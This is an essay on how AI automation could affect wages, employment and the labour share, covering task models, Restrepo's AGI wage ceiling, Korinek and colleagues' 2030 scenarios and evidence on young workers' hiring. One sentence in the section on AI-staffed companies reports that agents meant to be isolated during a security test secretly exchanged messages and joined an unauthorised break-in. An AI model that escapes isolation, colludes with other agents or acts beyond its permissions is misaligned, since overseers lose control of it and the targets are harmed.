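Once AI does people's old tasks, their earnings depend on what other work they can do and what buyers will pay for it when AI labour is plentiful. Economists usually study this with a task model, in which output combines many tasks, such as drafting, selling, lifting and repairing. Each task is done by people or AI, whichever is cheaper. As AI gets cheaper, it takes over more tasks, and the people who used to do them compete for the rest.

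The effect on wages depends heavily on whether more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. A hospital that could complete unlimited paperwork would still need nurses. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is low when tasks depend on each other. When it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output however abundant the others become.

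### When half the tasks become free

Suppose there are two equally important groups of tasks and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two amounts of work:

output = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

where *a* and *b* are the amounts of work in each group compared with today. Both start at 1, so output is 1. Now AI takes over the first group and does unlimited amounts of it for nothing, so 1/*a* falls to zero. If the people in the second group carry on as before and nobody joins them, output doubles. If all the displaced workers move into the second group, *b* rises to 2 and output quadruples.

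Because the AI is free, all the income goes to people. Anyone working in the second group earns four times as much as before, whether or not others join them. Everyone's pay therefore quadruples if the half of the workforce that AI displaced can move into that group, but the displaced workers earn nothing if they can't.

More AI can't raise output any further, because the first group of tasks is already free. The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity.

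| Elasticity of substitution | Output if workers stay put | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of *a* × *b*. Doing a hundred times as much work in the first group makes output ten times as large even if nobody moves, and doing a million times as much makes it a thousand times as large. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increases would make output 1.98 and 2.00 times as large. Tadepalli's sixfold limit on the gain from automating half of AI research corresponds to an elasticity of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether the researchers move.

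### Wages that rise and then fall

AI labour will not be free while chips are scarce. Suppose there are *K* AI workers for every person, where an AI worker is enough computing power to do one person's work. If AI can do a share *β* of all tasks and people do the rest, output per person at an elasticity of 0.5 is

output = 1 / (*β*²/*K* + (1 − *β*)²)

and the wage is what one more person would add. The table assumes nine AI workers per person and lets people move freely to any task that AI can't do.

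| Share of tasks AI can do | Output per person | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At first, AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and people gain by moving to them. Wages peak at 4.3 times their original level when AI can do about 68% of tasks. They then fall because people crowd into so few tasks that their work is no longer scarce. Once AI can do 90% of tasks, some people have to do the same tasks as AI, so everyone earns what an AI worker earns. With 99 AI workers per person, wages rise higher and then fall more steeply. They reach 30 times their original level when AI can do 90% of tasks, and are back where they began at 99%.

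In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects a path of this kind, with wages probably rising until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapsing. If that is right, workers could infer very little from several years of rising pay about what would happen when AI learned the last few tasks. The labour share is a better warning sign, because in the table it is already falling while wages still rise. In the most extreme scenario to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the labour share drops from 60% to 45%.

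### Pay once AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out where wages end up if AI can do every task and computing power keeps growing. He defines AGI as the ability to do all valuable work, including physical work, with some finite amount of compute. Using AGI for a given task may still be too expensive.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work (later renamed supplementary work). Output can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, advancing science, delivering goods and maintaining national security. Growth can continue without more accessory work, which might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

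A small economy with two bottleneck tasks illustrates most of the results. One unit of output takes an hour of paperwork and an hour of repairs. A hundred people can make 50 units an hour, so each earns half a unit an hour. One AI chip can do paperwork as fast as a person, but it takes ten chips, with the robots they control, to do repairs as fast as a person.

| | Chips | Output per hour | Pay per person | Labour share |
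|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| AI can do paperwork | 11,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| AI can do both | 11,000 | 1,091 | 0.91 | 8% |
| AI can do both | 1.1 million | 100,091 | 0.91 | 0.09% |

When AI can do only paperwork, everyone moves to repairs and output doubles. Most chips stand idle, so chips earn nothing and people receive all the income. Once AI can do repairs too, a unit of output takes 11 chip-hours, so each chip earns one-eleventh of a unit an hour. A person doing repairs frees ten chips for other work, and so earns ten-elevenths of a unit an hour, or about 0.91.

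From then on, every 11 extra chips add one unit of output. In Restrepo's general version, if AI does some of every kind of work,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *c* × *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of people, *c* is the compute needed to replace one of them and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. (People with different skills have different values of *c*.) Before AGI, more compute made each worker more productive. Afterwards, compute and people simply add to each other, and output grows as fast as compute does. Each person earns *A* × *c* however large the economy becomes, so the labour share shrinks towards zero without anyone's pay having to fall.

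People doing accessory work earn less than *A* × *c*, because at a higher wage employers would use chips instead. Fortune (2026) presents this part of the paper as a reason to expect that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. That would be little reassurance to the people who do this work, since in the model they keep it because there are already so many of them that their labour is cheap.

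### Why wages could end up higher

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as they were before any automation. If some workers withdrew to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages there. In an efficient competitive economy, their labour must already add at least that much to output, or total output would rise if they withdrew. In the two-task economy, people could make half a unit for themselves, so nobody has to accept less. They earn more than that because they can specialise in repairs, which take the most compute to replace.

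The comparison is with an economy that has no AI or computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that today's workers start from partial automation and may not gain from full automation. In the table, for example, the pay of people who already had AI for paperwork would fall from 1 to 0.91 when AI learned to do repairs. If repairs needed only one chip, their pay would fall to 0.50, and the theorem would still hold.

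How suddenly wages fall depends on what holds automation back. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, employers automate gradually as they get more chips. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout this transition, although some workers are worse off while AI takes over their tasks. If chips are plentiful but AI has to learn each task, wages jump up or down whenever it learns one. When AI learns the last task a worker can do, that worker's pay drops at once to the cost of the compute needed to replace them. A chip shortage like the one described in the previous section would therefore protect people from sudden losses for a time.

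That protection could last a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, such as visual checks, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### The wage ceiling in dollars

Restrepo doesn't give a dollar figure, but the result is easy to express as one:

wage ceiling = rent per chip-hour × chip-hours needed to replace an hour of the person's work

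The March 2026 rent for an H100 chip was $2.35 an hour. The compute needed is much less certain.

| Compute needed for an hour of work | H100 chip-hours | Wage ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Milkweed's estimate for expert work that AI can do | 0.5 | $1.20 |
| 10^16 operations a second, Restrepo's low figure for a brain | 5 | $12 |
| 10^18 operations a second, the high figure for a brain | 500 | $1,175 |

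The last two rows assume that chips run at their peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, and that AI would have to do as many operations as the brain. The ceiling on a person's wage is set by the task they can do that would take AI the most compute. An accountant who could also repair boilers would therefore have the higher of the two jobs' ceilings. The ceiling also rises and falls with the rent for chips.

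A wage ceiling of $1.20 an hour is consistent with the proof that wages don't fall below their original level, because prices fall as well. If AI and robots could do any work for $1.20 an hour, a table that took ten hours to make would cost $12 instead of $600, and ten hours' pay would still buy it. This works only for things whose cost is all labour or compute, so it would not make the land under a house any cheaper.

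The labour share also cannot exceed the share of all computing power that people provide. If each brain performs 10^16 operations a second, eight billion people provide 8 × 10^25. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 4 × 10^22. AI computing power would have to grow 2,000-fold to match people, which would take a little over eight years if it doubled every nine months. At 10^18 operations a second per brain, it would take 13 years. The ceiling would not force the labour share down to a half until then, but the labour share could fall that far sooner if AI needs far less compute than the brain, as Milkweed's estimate implies.

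### Comparative advantage and subsistence

The most popular argument that people will keep well-paid work is that there will always be more valuable uses for AI. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour spent on deals is worth more. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which means that people can be worse than AI at everything and still find work where their disadvantage is smallest, provided that AI is limited in a way that people aren't. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit.

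In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute can produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000 of value, so the human doctor keeps the job.

The example shows who does the work but not what the doctor is paid. If a fifth of the compute could do a fifth as much good, it would replace the human doctor at a cost of $400. The appointment is worth only $200, so the doctor could charge up to that amount. If engineering projects ran out and the price of all the compute fell to $500, a fifth of it would cost $100, and the doctor could charge no more than that. If the price fell to $5, the limit would be $1. Comparative advantage would hold in every case and the doctor would still have work, but the pay would eventually be too low to live on.

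Smith answers that the price of compute won't fall like that, because a society with more AI is richer and spends more. The best uses of AI therefore become more valuable, and the opportunity cost of using it for anything else rises without limit. Restrepo finds instead that, with technology unchanged, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, because doubling compute doubles the output of everything.

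Restrepo also extends the model to science. If AI does research too, better technology makes all work more productive, and the model implies that wages rise with technology. Technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of compute divided by a number, *β*, that is higher when ideas are harder to find. If compute grew 30% a year and *β* were 3, technology and wages would grow about 10% a year and output about 40%. Pay would double in around seven years, while the labour share would fall by about a fifth each year. This is close to what Smith hopes for. But the result holds only if the compute needed to replace a person has stopped falling, and better algorithms are currently cutting it severalfold a year.

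Other writers think people infer too much from comparative advantage. Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replies to Smith that the theory's simplifying assumptions don't hold for AI this strong. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* similarly argues that the theory would still hold if workers kept some leftover tasks at a fraction of their present wages.

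Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. He considers AI that can replace people at all work, including physical work and any new jobs that might appear. Wages could fall because some resources, such as land and minerals, are hard for people or AI to make more of, and as more workers share them, each additional worker adds less output. In the simplest model, if such resources earn a share *s* of output and AI makes the total workforce *n* times as large, wages are multiplied by *n*^(−*s*).

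| Workforce including AI | Wage if resources earn 10% | Wage if resources earn 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 million times as large | 0.25 | 0.016 |

In the right-hand column, a thousandfold increase in the workforce would reduce the buying power of a $60 hourly wage to about $7.50. Technology would have to become eight times as productive to offset this. Restrepo's proof fails here too, because people in a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

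Smith accepts that comparative advantage may not protect people from AI. Horses kept theirs at pulling things when cars arrived, but city land and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable in other uses, so their numbers collapsed. The same could happen to people if AI bid up the price of energy. Smith thinks governments would step in before people starved, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He also doubts that energy is what limits AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled every four years while energy prices have barely changed. Electricity makes up a tiny share of the price of the best models, which supports his view, though that share would grow if chips became cheap.

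The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith claims only that everyone could have a good job, and Barnett claims only that wages could fall below subsistence. The same models can produce either outcome, depending on the assumptions about fixed resources and technology. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also receive income from investments and other sources.

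### When AI workers can run a company

These models add up the work of separate people and AIs, but most people work in organisations, where being good at a task is only part of the job. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers build on each other's efforts. More competence raises output per worker in a company of any size. Better coordination makes larger companies worthwhile. In their main example the most productive size is

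best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

At a score of 0.75, typical of the people in the example, the best company size is six. At 0.9 it is about 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger company always produces more per worker.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators who are poor at both jobs. Coders and writers depend on each other, with the same elasticity of 0.5 as in the example of free tasks. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a balanced team has a competence of 5. This is why teams of people can still compete with an AI that is better than the average person working alone.

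When AI reaches the average person's level, all 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30, where 1 is the cost of running one AI copy. Pay falls because anyone can make more copies, which drives down the price of what the human teams sell. The lower price also offsets some of the loss for workers who buy those products. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

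If AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks but no better at coordinating, managing AI becomes the more valuable skill, and coordinators earn 0.48 while specialists earn 0.39. If instead AI's coordination skill passes 1 while its task skills stay ordinary, one giant AI company takes over the large market. The specialists find work in a smaller market, and some coordinators lose their jobs because AI can work without them.

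Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In a version of the model where people won't work for less than the cost of an AI copy, mixed companies gradually employ fewer specialists as AI's task skills improve. When coordination improves instead, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85. At that point, companies staffed only by AI become cheaper than companies staffed only by people, and all 12 lose their jobs.

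Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and concede that the formula behind the example is a little ad hoc, so the exact numbers hold only under that formula. The example is useful because it shows how employment could barely react to years of better AI test scores and then change quickly, since the tests measure AIs working alone.

AI seems to be well short of the threshold at present. According to studies that Imas and colleagues cite, systems of several cooperating language models fail on 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents makes sequential planning 39–70% worse. Copies of one model do have an advantage over human colleagues, because they can pass on everything they know about a job directly. But they can also coordinate when they are not supposed to, and getting them to cooperate on the assigned task may be harder. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were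 supposed to be working in isolation during a security test found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

### Physical work and work that buyers want from people

A few tasks that AI never takes over could affect wages more than all the tasks it does take over. Suppose that, in the earlier economy with an elasticity of 0.5, AI never takes over a quarter of all tasks.

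| AI workers per person | Wage if a quarter of tasks stay human | Labour share | Wage if AI can do everything | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 13 | 92% | 1 | 1% |
| 999 | 16 | 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

More AI pushes the labour share of income towards 100% if there is a permanent human bottleneck and towards zero if there isn't. Physical work is the most likely bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from Hans Moravec's observation that perception and movement come easily to people but take enormous amounts of computation, while logic and mathematics take relatively little. If physical tasks need enough compute, people can keep doing them for a long time and labour keeps a positive share of income. This lasts indefinitely only if machines can never do the work or computing power stops growing. Otherwise, the high cost of replacing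 workers such as plumbers raises the wage ceiling and postpones the fall in the labour share.

The gain would also depend on office workers being able to become plumbers. If they couldn't, existing plumbers would earn much more, and former office workers would be like the displaced half of the workforce in the first example.

Some buyers may want a person no matter how good the machine is. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, raises this "relational sector" as one thing that might stay scarce. Restrepo suspects that compute could provide the human touch too. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a person. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where spectators pay partly to see human struggle, so a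 machine that outran every sprinter would be a different product.

Whether such work could support wages in general depends on how much people spend on it as they get richer. Suppose average income rises a hundredfold, and the only paid work left is services that buyers want a person to provide. If people spent 5% of their income on these services, total pay would be five times today's national income. Workers receive about 60% of national income now, so average pay would rise about eightfold even though their share would fall to 5%. If spending on these services instead stayed at the equivalent of 5% of today's income, average pay would fall by 92%.

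Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, which favours the first case. But patients and students mostly pay for a cure or an education, and only some of them would pay extra to get it from a person.

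## How quickly jobs and output could change

Most wage models compare one settled economy with another and skip the years in between, when people lose jobs and look for new ones. Korinek and colleagues simulate those years month by month for the United States, up to the start of 2030. They separate cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers, from all others, and assume that AI affects only tasks in the cognitive group.

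Economists' estimates of AI's economic effect differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's projection that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years with earlier scenarios by Anton Korinek in which output grows by up to 18% a year. The new model can produce results close to either, depending on its inputs. Its three scenarios have no probabilities attached.

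### What goes into the scenarios

| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
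| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Cognitive occupations account for 62% of the work, so the 30% in the extreme scenario is almost half of all cognitive work.

All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026. The researchers estimate from records of Claude use that AI affected 14% of tasks, and from surveys of firms that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. These estimates imply that AI had a part in 1.4% of all work. That share would have to double every nine and a half months to reach 30% by 2030. In the modest scenario, it doubles every 28 months.

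The researchers assume that both shares follow S-shaped curves, which give the following path.

| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| Mid-2029 | 3.5% | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Almost all of the economic difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In the extreme scenario, AI takes on more work in the last 18 months than in all the years before.

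### What comes out

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
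| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of the work, and it cuts the cost of that work by 0.45 in logarithms, which is the 57% gain in the first table. Labour costs make up 60% of the economy, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2%. Most of the remaining rise in output comes from investment, because automated work needs computers and data centres. The economy ends up with 14% more capital than it would have had without AI.

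When design and paperwork get cheaper, builders and nurses become the bottleneck, so pay rises outside the cognitive occupations. The model's elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the previous section's examples.

AI's effect on research makes little difference in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been. The model leaves out any feedback from better research to better AI, so such feedback can be reflected only in the assumptions in the first table. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates would find even the extreme assumptions slow, because in them AI can affect only 80% of cognitive work by 2030.

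### Why a faster change means more unemployment

Suppose 12 of every 100 workers have to change occupations and each takes eight months to find a job in the new one. The number out of work at any one time is the number displaced each year times the length of the search in years.

| Time the whole move takes | Displaced each year | Extra people out of work at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.6 | 0.4 |
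| 10 years | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 4 | 2.7 |

The same 12 people end up in the same new jobs in every row. A rapid change would probably also lengthen each person's job search, because more people would compete for each opening. If the search took 16 months, the three-year move would leave about five people out of work at a time.

Korinek and colleagues' model adds employers and wages to this. As AI takes over tasks, the pay at which every cognitive worker could keep a job falls. Actual pay falls more slowly, closing only half of the gap in a year, so employers want fewer workers at the going rate. They first stop replacing staff who leave, then lay off any workers they still don't need.

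In normal times, about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, or roughly 7.5% a year. Employers could make the substantial scenario's 3.9% cut over three and a half years almost entirely by not replacing people who leave. In the extreme scenario, they cut about a tenth of cognitive jobs a year once the decline is under way. Departures can't cover that, especially since fewer people leave when other jobs are scarce.

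A hiring freeze still causes unemployment, because people who leave one cognitive job struggle to find another and have less success looking elsewhere. Among unemployed people who found a job between 2010 and 2019, 19% of cognitive workers moved to other occupations and 11% of other workers moved into cognitive ones. The researchers infer that searching for a job outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as searching within it. They keep that figure in the modest scenario and lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

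They have some grounds for doing so. Only 10% of managers and professionals who found work crossed over, compared with 28% of sales and office workers. A wave of displaced people would also be looking for jobs that other employers had not yet created. But nobody has observed such a wave, so the 4% is a judgement. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is therefore driven by a harder job search as well as faster change. The scenario also assumes that growing occupations advertise new jobs more quickly, which reduces unemployment.

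### How far the results depend on pay and capital

The researchers reran the extreme scenario with pay that adjusts faster or more slowly.

| Share of the pay gap left after a year | Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment | Output, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| 50% (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
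| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

The amount of AI is identical in every row. Cognitive workers lose out either way, through lower pay if pay can fall quickly and through unemployment if it can't. Economists don't agree on a value for this setting. People who stay in their jobs rarely take a pay cut, which suggests about 90%, but people who change jobs often accept much lower pay. A forecast of the unemployment rate therefore depends partly on how employers and workers settle pay, which AI benchmarks don't measure.

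The second check varies how readily investors supply more capital. In the main version, a 1% rise in the rent on capital increases the supply by 3%, and average pay in the extreme scenario ends up 9.7% higher than without AI. If the supply increases by only 1%, average pay ends up 9.2% lower, and the gain in output shrinks from 32% to 21%. With unlimited capital at the old rent, average pay would be 30% higher.

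Korinek and colleagues fix the amount of automation in advance, so in their model a capital shortage only makes capital more expensive and leaves less for wages. In Restrepo's model, a chip shortage slows automation, which protects workers for a time. A real shortage would probably have some of both effects.

The model also leaves out several things that could make the transition harder. It assumes that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay, that people who lose their jobs don't hurt other businesses by spending less, and that robotics doesn't advance, which keeps the electrician's job safe. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists unresolved objections from outside economists. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink. If they are right, most of the model's job losses would disappear. Others thought the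 extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated changes already visible in the data.

### Do organisations set the pace?

This model multiplies what AI can do by how much people use it, so the two matter equally. If AI could do every cognitive task by 2030 but people used it for only 20% of that work, as in the modest scenario, AI would be involved in 12.5% of all work. That is about the same share as in the substantial scenario, where AI is far less capable.

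In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed at which its abilities improve. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They would study how to make testing faster, a question they think most people on either side of the debate ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

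Economists call the delay such technologies bring a productivity "J-curve". *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains that it arises when firms have to spend heavily on reorganising themselves before any gain shows up in the statistics. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, thinks companies are at the bottom of that curve now. 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese report of a discussion at Harvard, gives his example of large firms whose data are held behind internal barriers. A capable model may achieve little there until the firm has reorganised its data and supplied the context.

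Firms might need to reorganise less for human-level AI than they did for earlier tools. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to get the most from electric motors. An AI that could read the staff manual, answer email and use the same software as a new employee could take over an existing job without anyone redesigning the job. It could also sort out the firm's data itself and share what it learned about the firm with its copies. Competitors staffed by AI from the start would put pressure on firms that were slow to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the broader objection that people like the comparison with ordinary technologies partly because they want it to be true.

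This reply is most convincing for work that a customer buys remotely and judges by the result, such as translation or bookkeeping. It is much less convincing for a trial that has to follow patients for three years, or a job that the law reserves for a licensed person. It also depends on AI being able to do the whole job. Firms using today's systems have to reorganise so that someone can choose which tasks to hand over, check the results and fit them into everyone else's work. Slow adoption of these systems is therefore weak evidence about how fast firms would adopt a complete substitute for an employee.

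### Young workers and hiring

The most detailed evidence of lost jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

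Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

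The employment gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures don't explain it, as they fell at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs. The effect on base pay has been small. Employment losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, while allowing for other explanations. They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

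| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

With all three, the margin of error includes no gap at all. Education accounts for most of the reduction, but it is unclear whether the estimate should allow for it. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before 2022, particularly during the pandemic.

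Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing is a slightly poor fit with ChatGPT as the cause, since it was released only at the end of that year. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market overall may explain much of the decline there.

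Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the effect on the economy would be small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations. The missing jobs amount to at most about 1% of employment. The gap fits the first stage of Korinek and colleagues' model, in which employers stop hiring before they lay anyone off. But a hiring freeze can shrink an occupation only as fast as people leave it, so a much faster change would require layoffs, and ADP's data show no sign of those.

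### McCrory's reading of unemployment

In a July essay, McCrory looked at unemployment instead of hiring and found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, with about one vacancy per unemployed person. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory thinks this is because Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's list, and because people with more expertise get better results from it.

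*Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the essay, adds that advertisements for software engineering jobs had been recovering since May 2025, faster than the average for other jobs. McCrory accepts that young people are finding it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but thinks there is too little evidence to blame AI for all of it. Since 2022 the US labour market has had its largest recorded cooling outside a recession, and new entrants are the first to suffer when firms neither hire nor fire.

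McCrory's result and the Stanford one can both be right. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer or accountant, so a freeze on entry-level hiring could leave unemployment in those occupations almost unchanged.

Lichtenberg presents the essay as a rebuttal of Dario Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. It is too early to rebut that warning, because unemployment would still be low now in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in only 1.4% of work in mid-2026, yet unemployment reaches 11.9% at the start of 2030, which is within Amodei's range and period. McCrory's own forecast, which covers just one year, is that AI won't noticeably raise unemployment.

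### Adoption and productivity

Surveys of adoption measure how many firms or people use AI, not how much work it does. According to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when larger firms are given more weight. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that the share of firms was about a quarter by December 2026, and above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

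Such surveys count a firm that uses AI for one newsletter the same as one that has automated its accounts, so the scenarios start with people using AI for only a tenth of the work it can affect. The number of firms using AI could level off while each firm gave it far more work, and the Census figures would barely show the increase.

Estimates of the gain on each task vary just as much. Conversations with Claude suggest that people complete the tasks they bring to it about five times as fast. Korinek and colleagues start from gains of only 35–57%, based on field trials and leading firms. Speaking at Harvard, McCrory estimated from users' task times that today's models, with no change in how people use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over ten years. That would compound to almost 20%, compared with Acemoglu's 0.71%.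 Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who led the discussion, replied that parts of the economy AI can't automate might limit the overall gain.

Official productivity figures don't yet favour either estimate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) puts growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter at the low end of its range for the past two years. That growth isn't far above the 1.7% a year that the scenarios assume for output per worker without AI. This is consistent with a J-curve, in which gains from AI wouldn't show up at this stage, but also with AI having produced no gains.

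Korinek expects the next year or two to be more informative, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. Under the scenarios' formulas, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in the year to mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 0.3 in the substantial one and 1.1 in the extreme one. Productivity growth often changes by more than 0.3 points from one year to the next for other reasons, so by then an extreme change might be visible in the figures, but the modest and substantial scenarios would be hard to tell apart.

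## Who gains and who loses when human labour earns less

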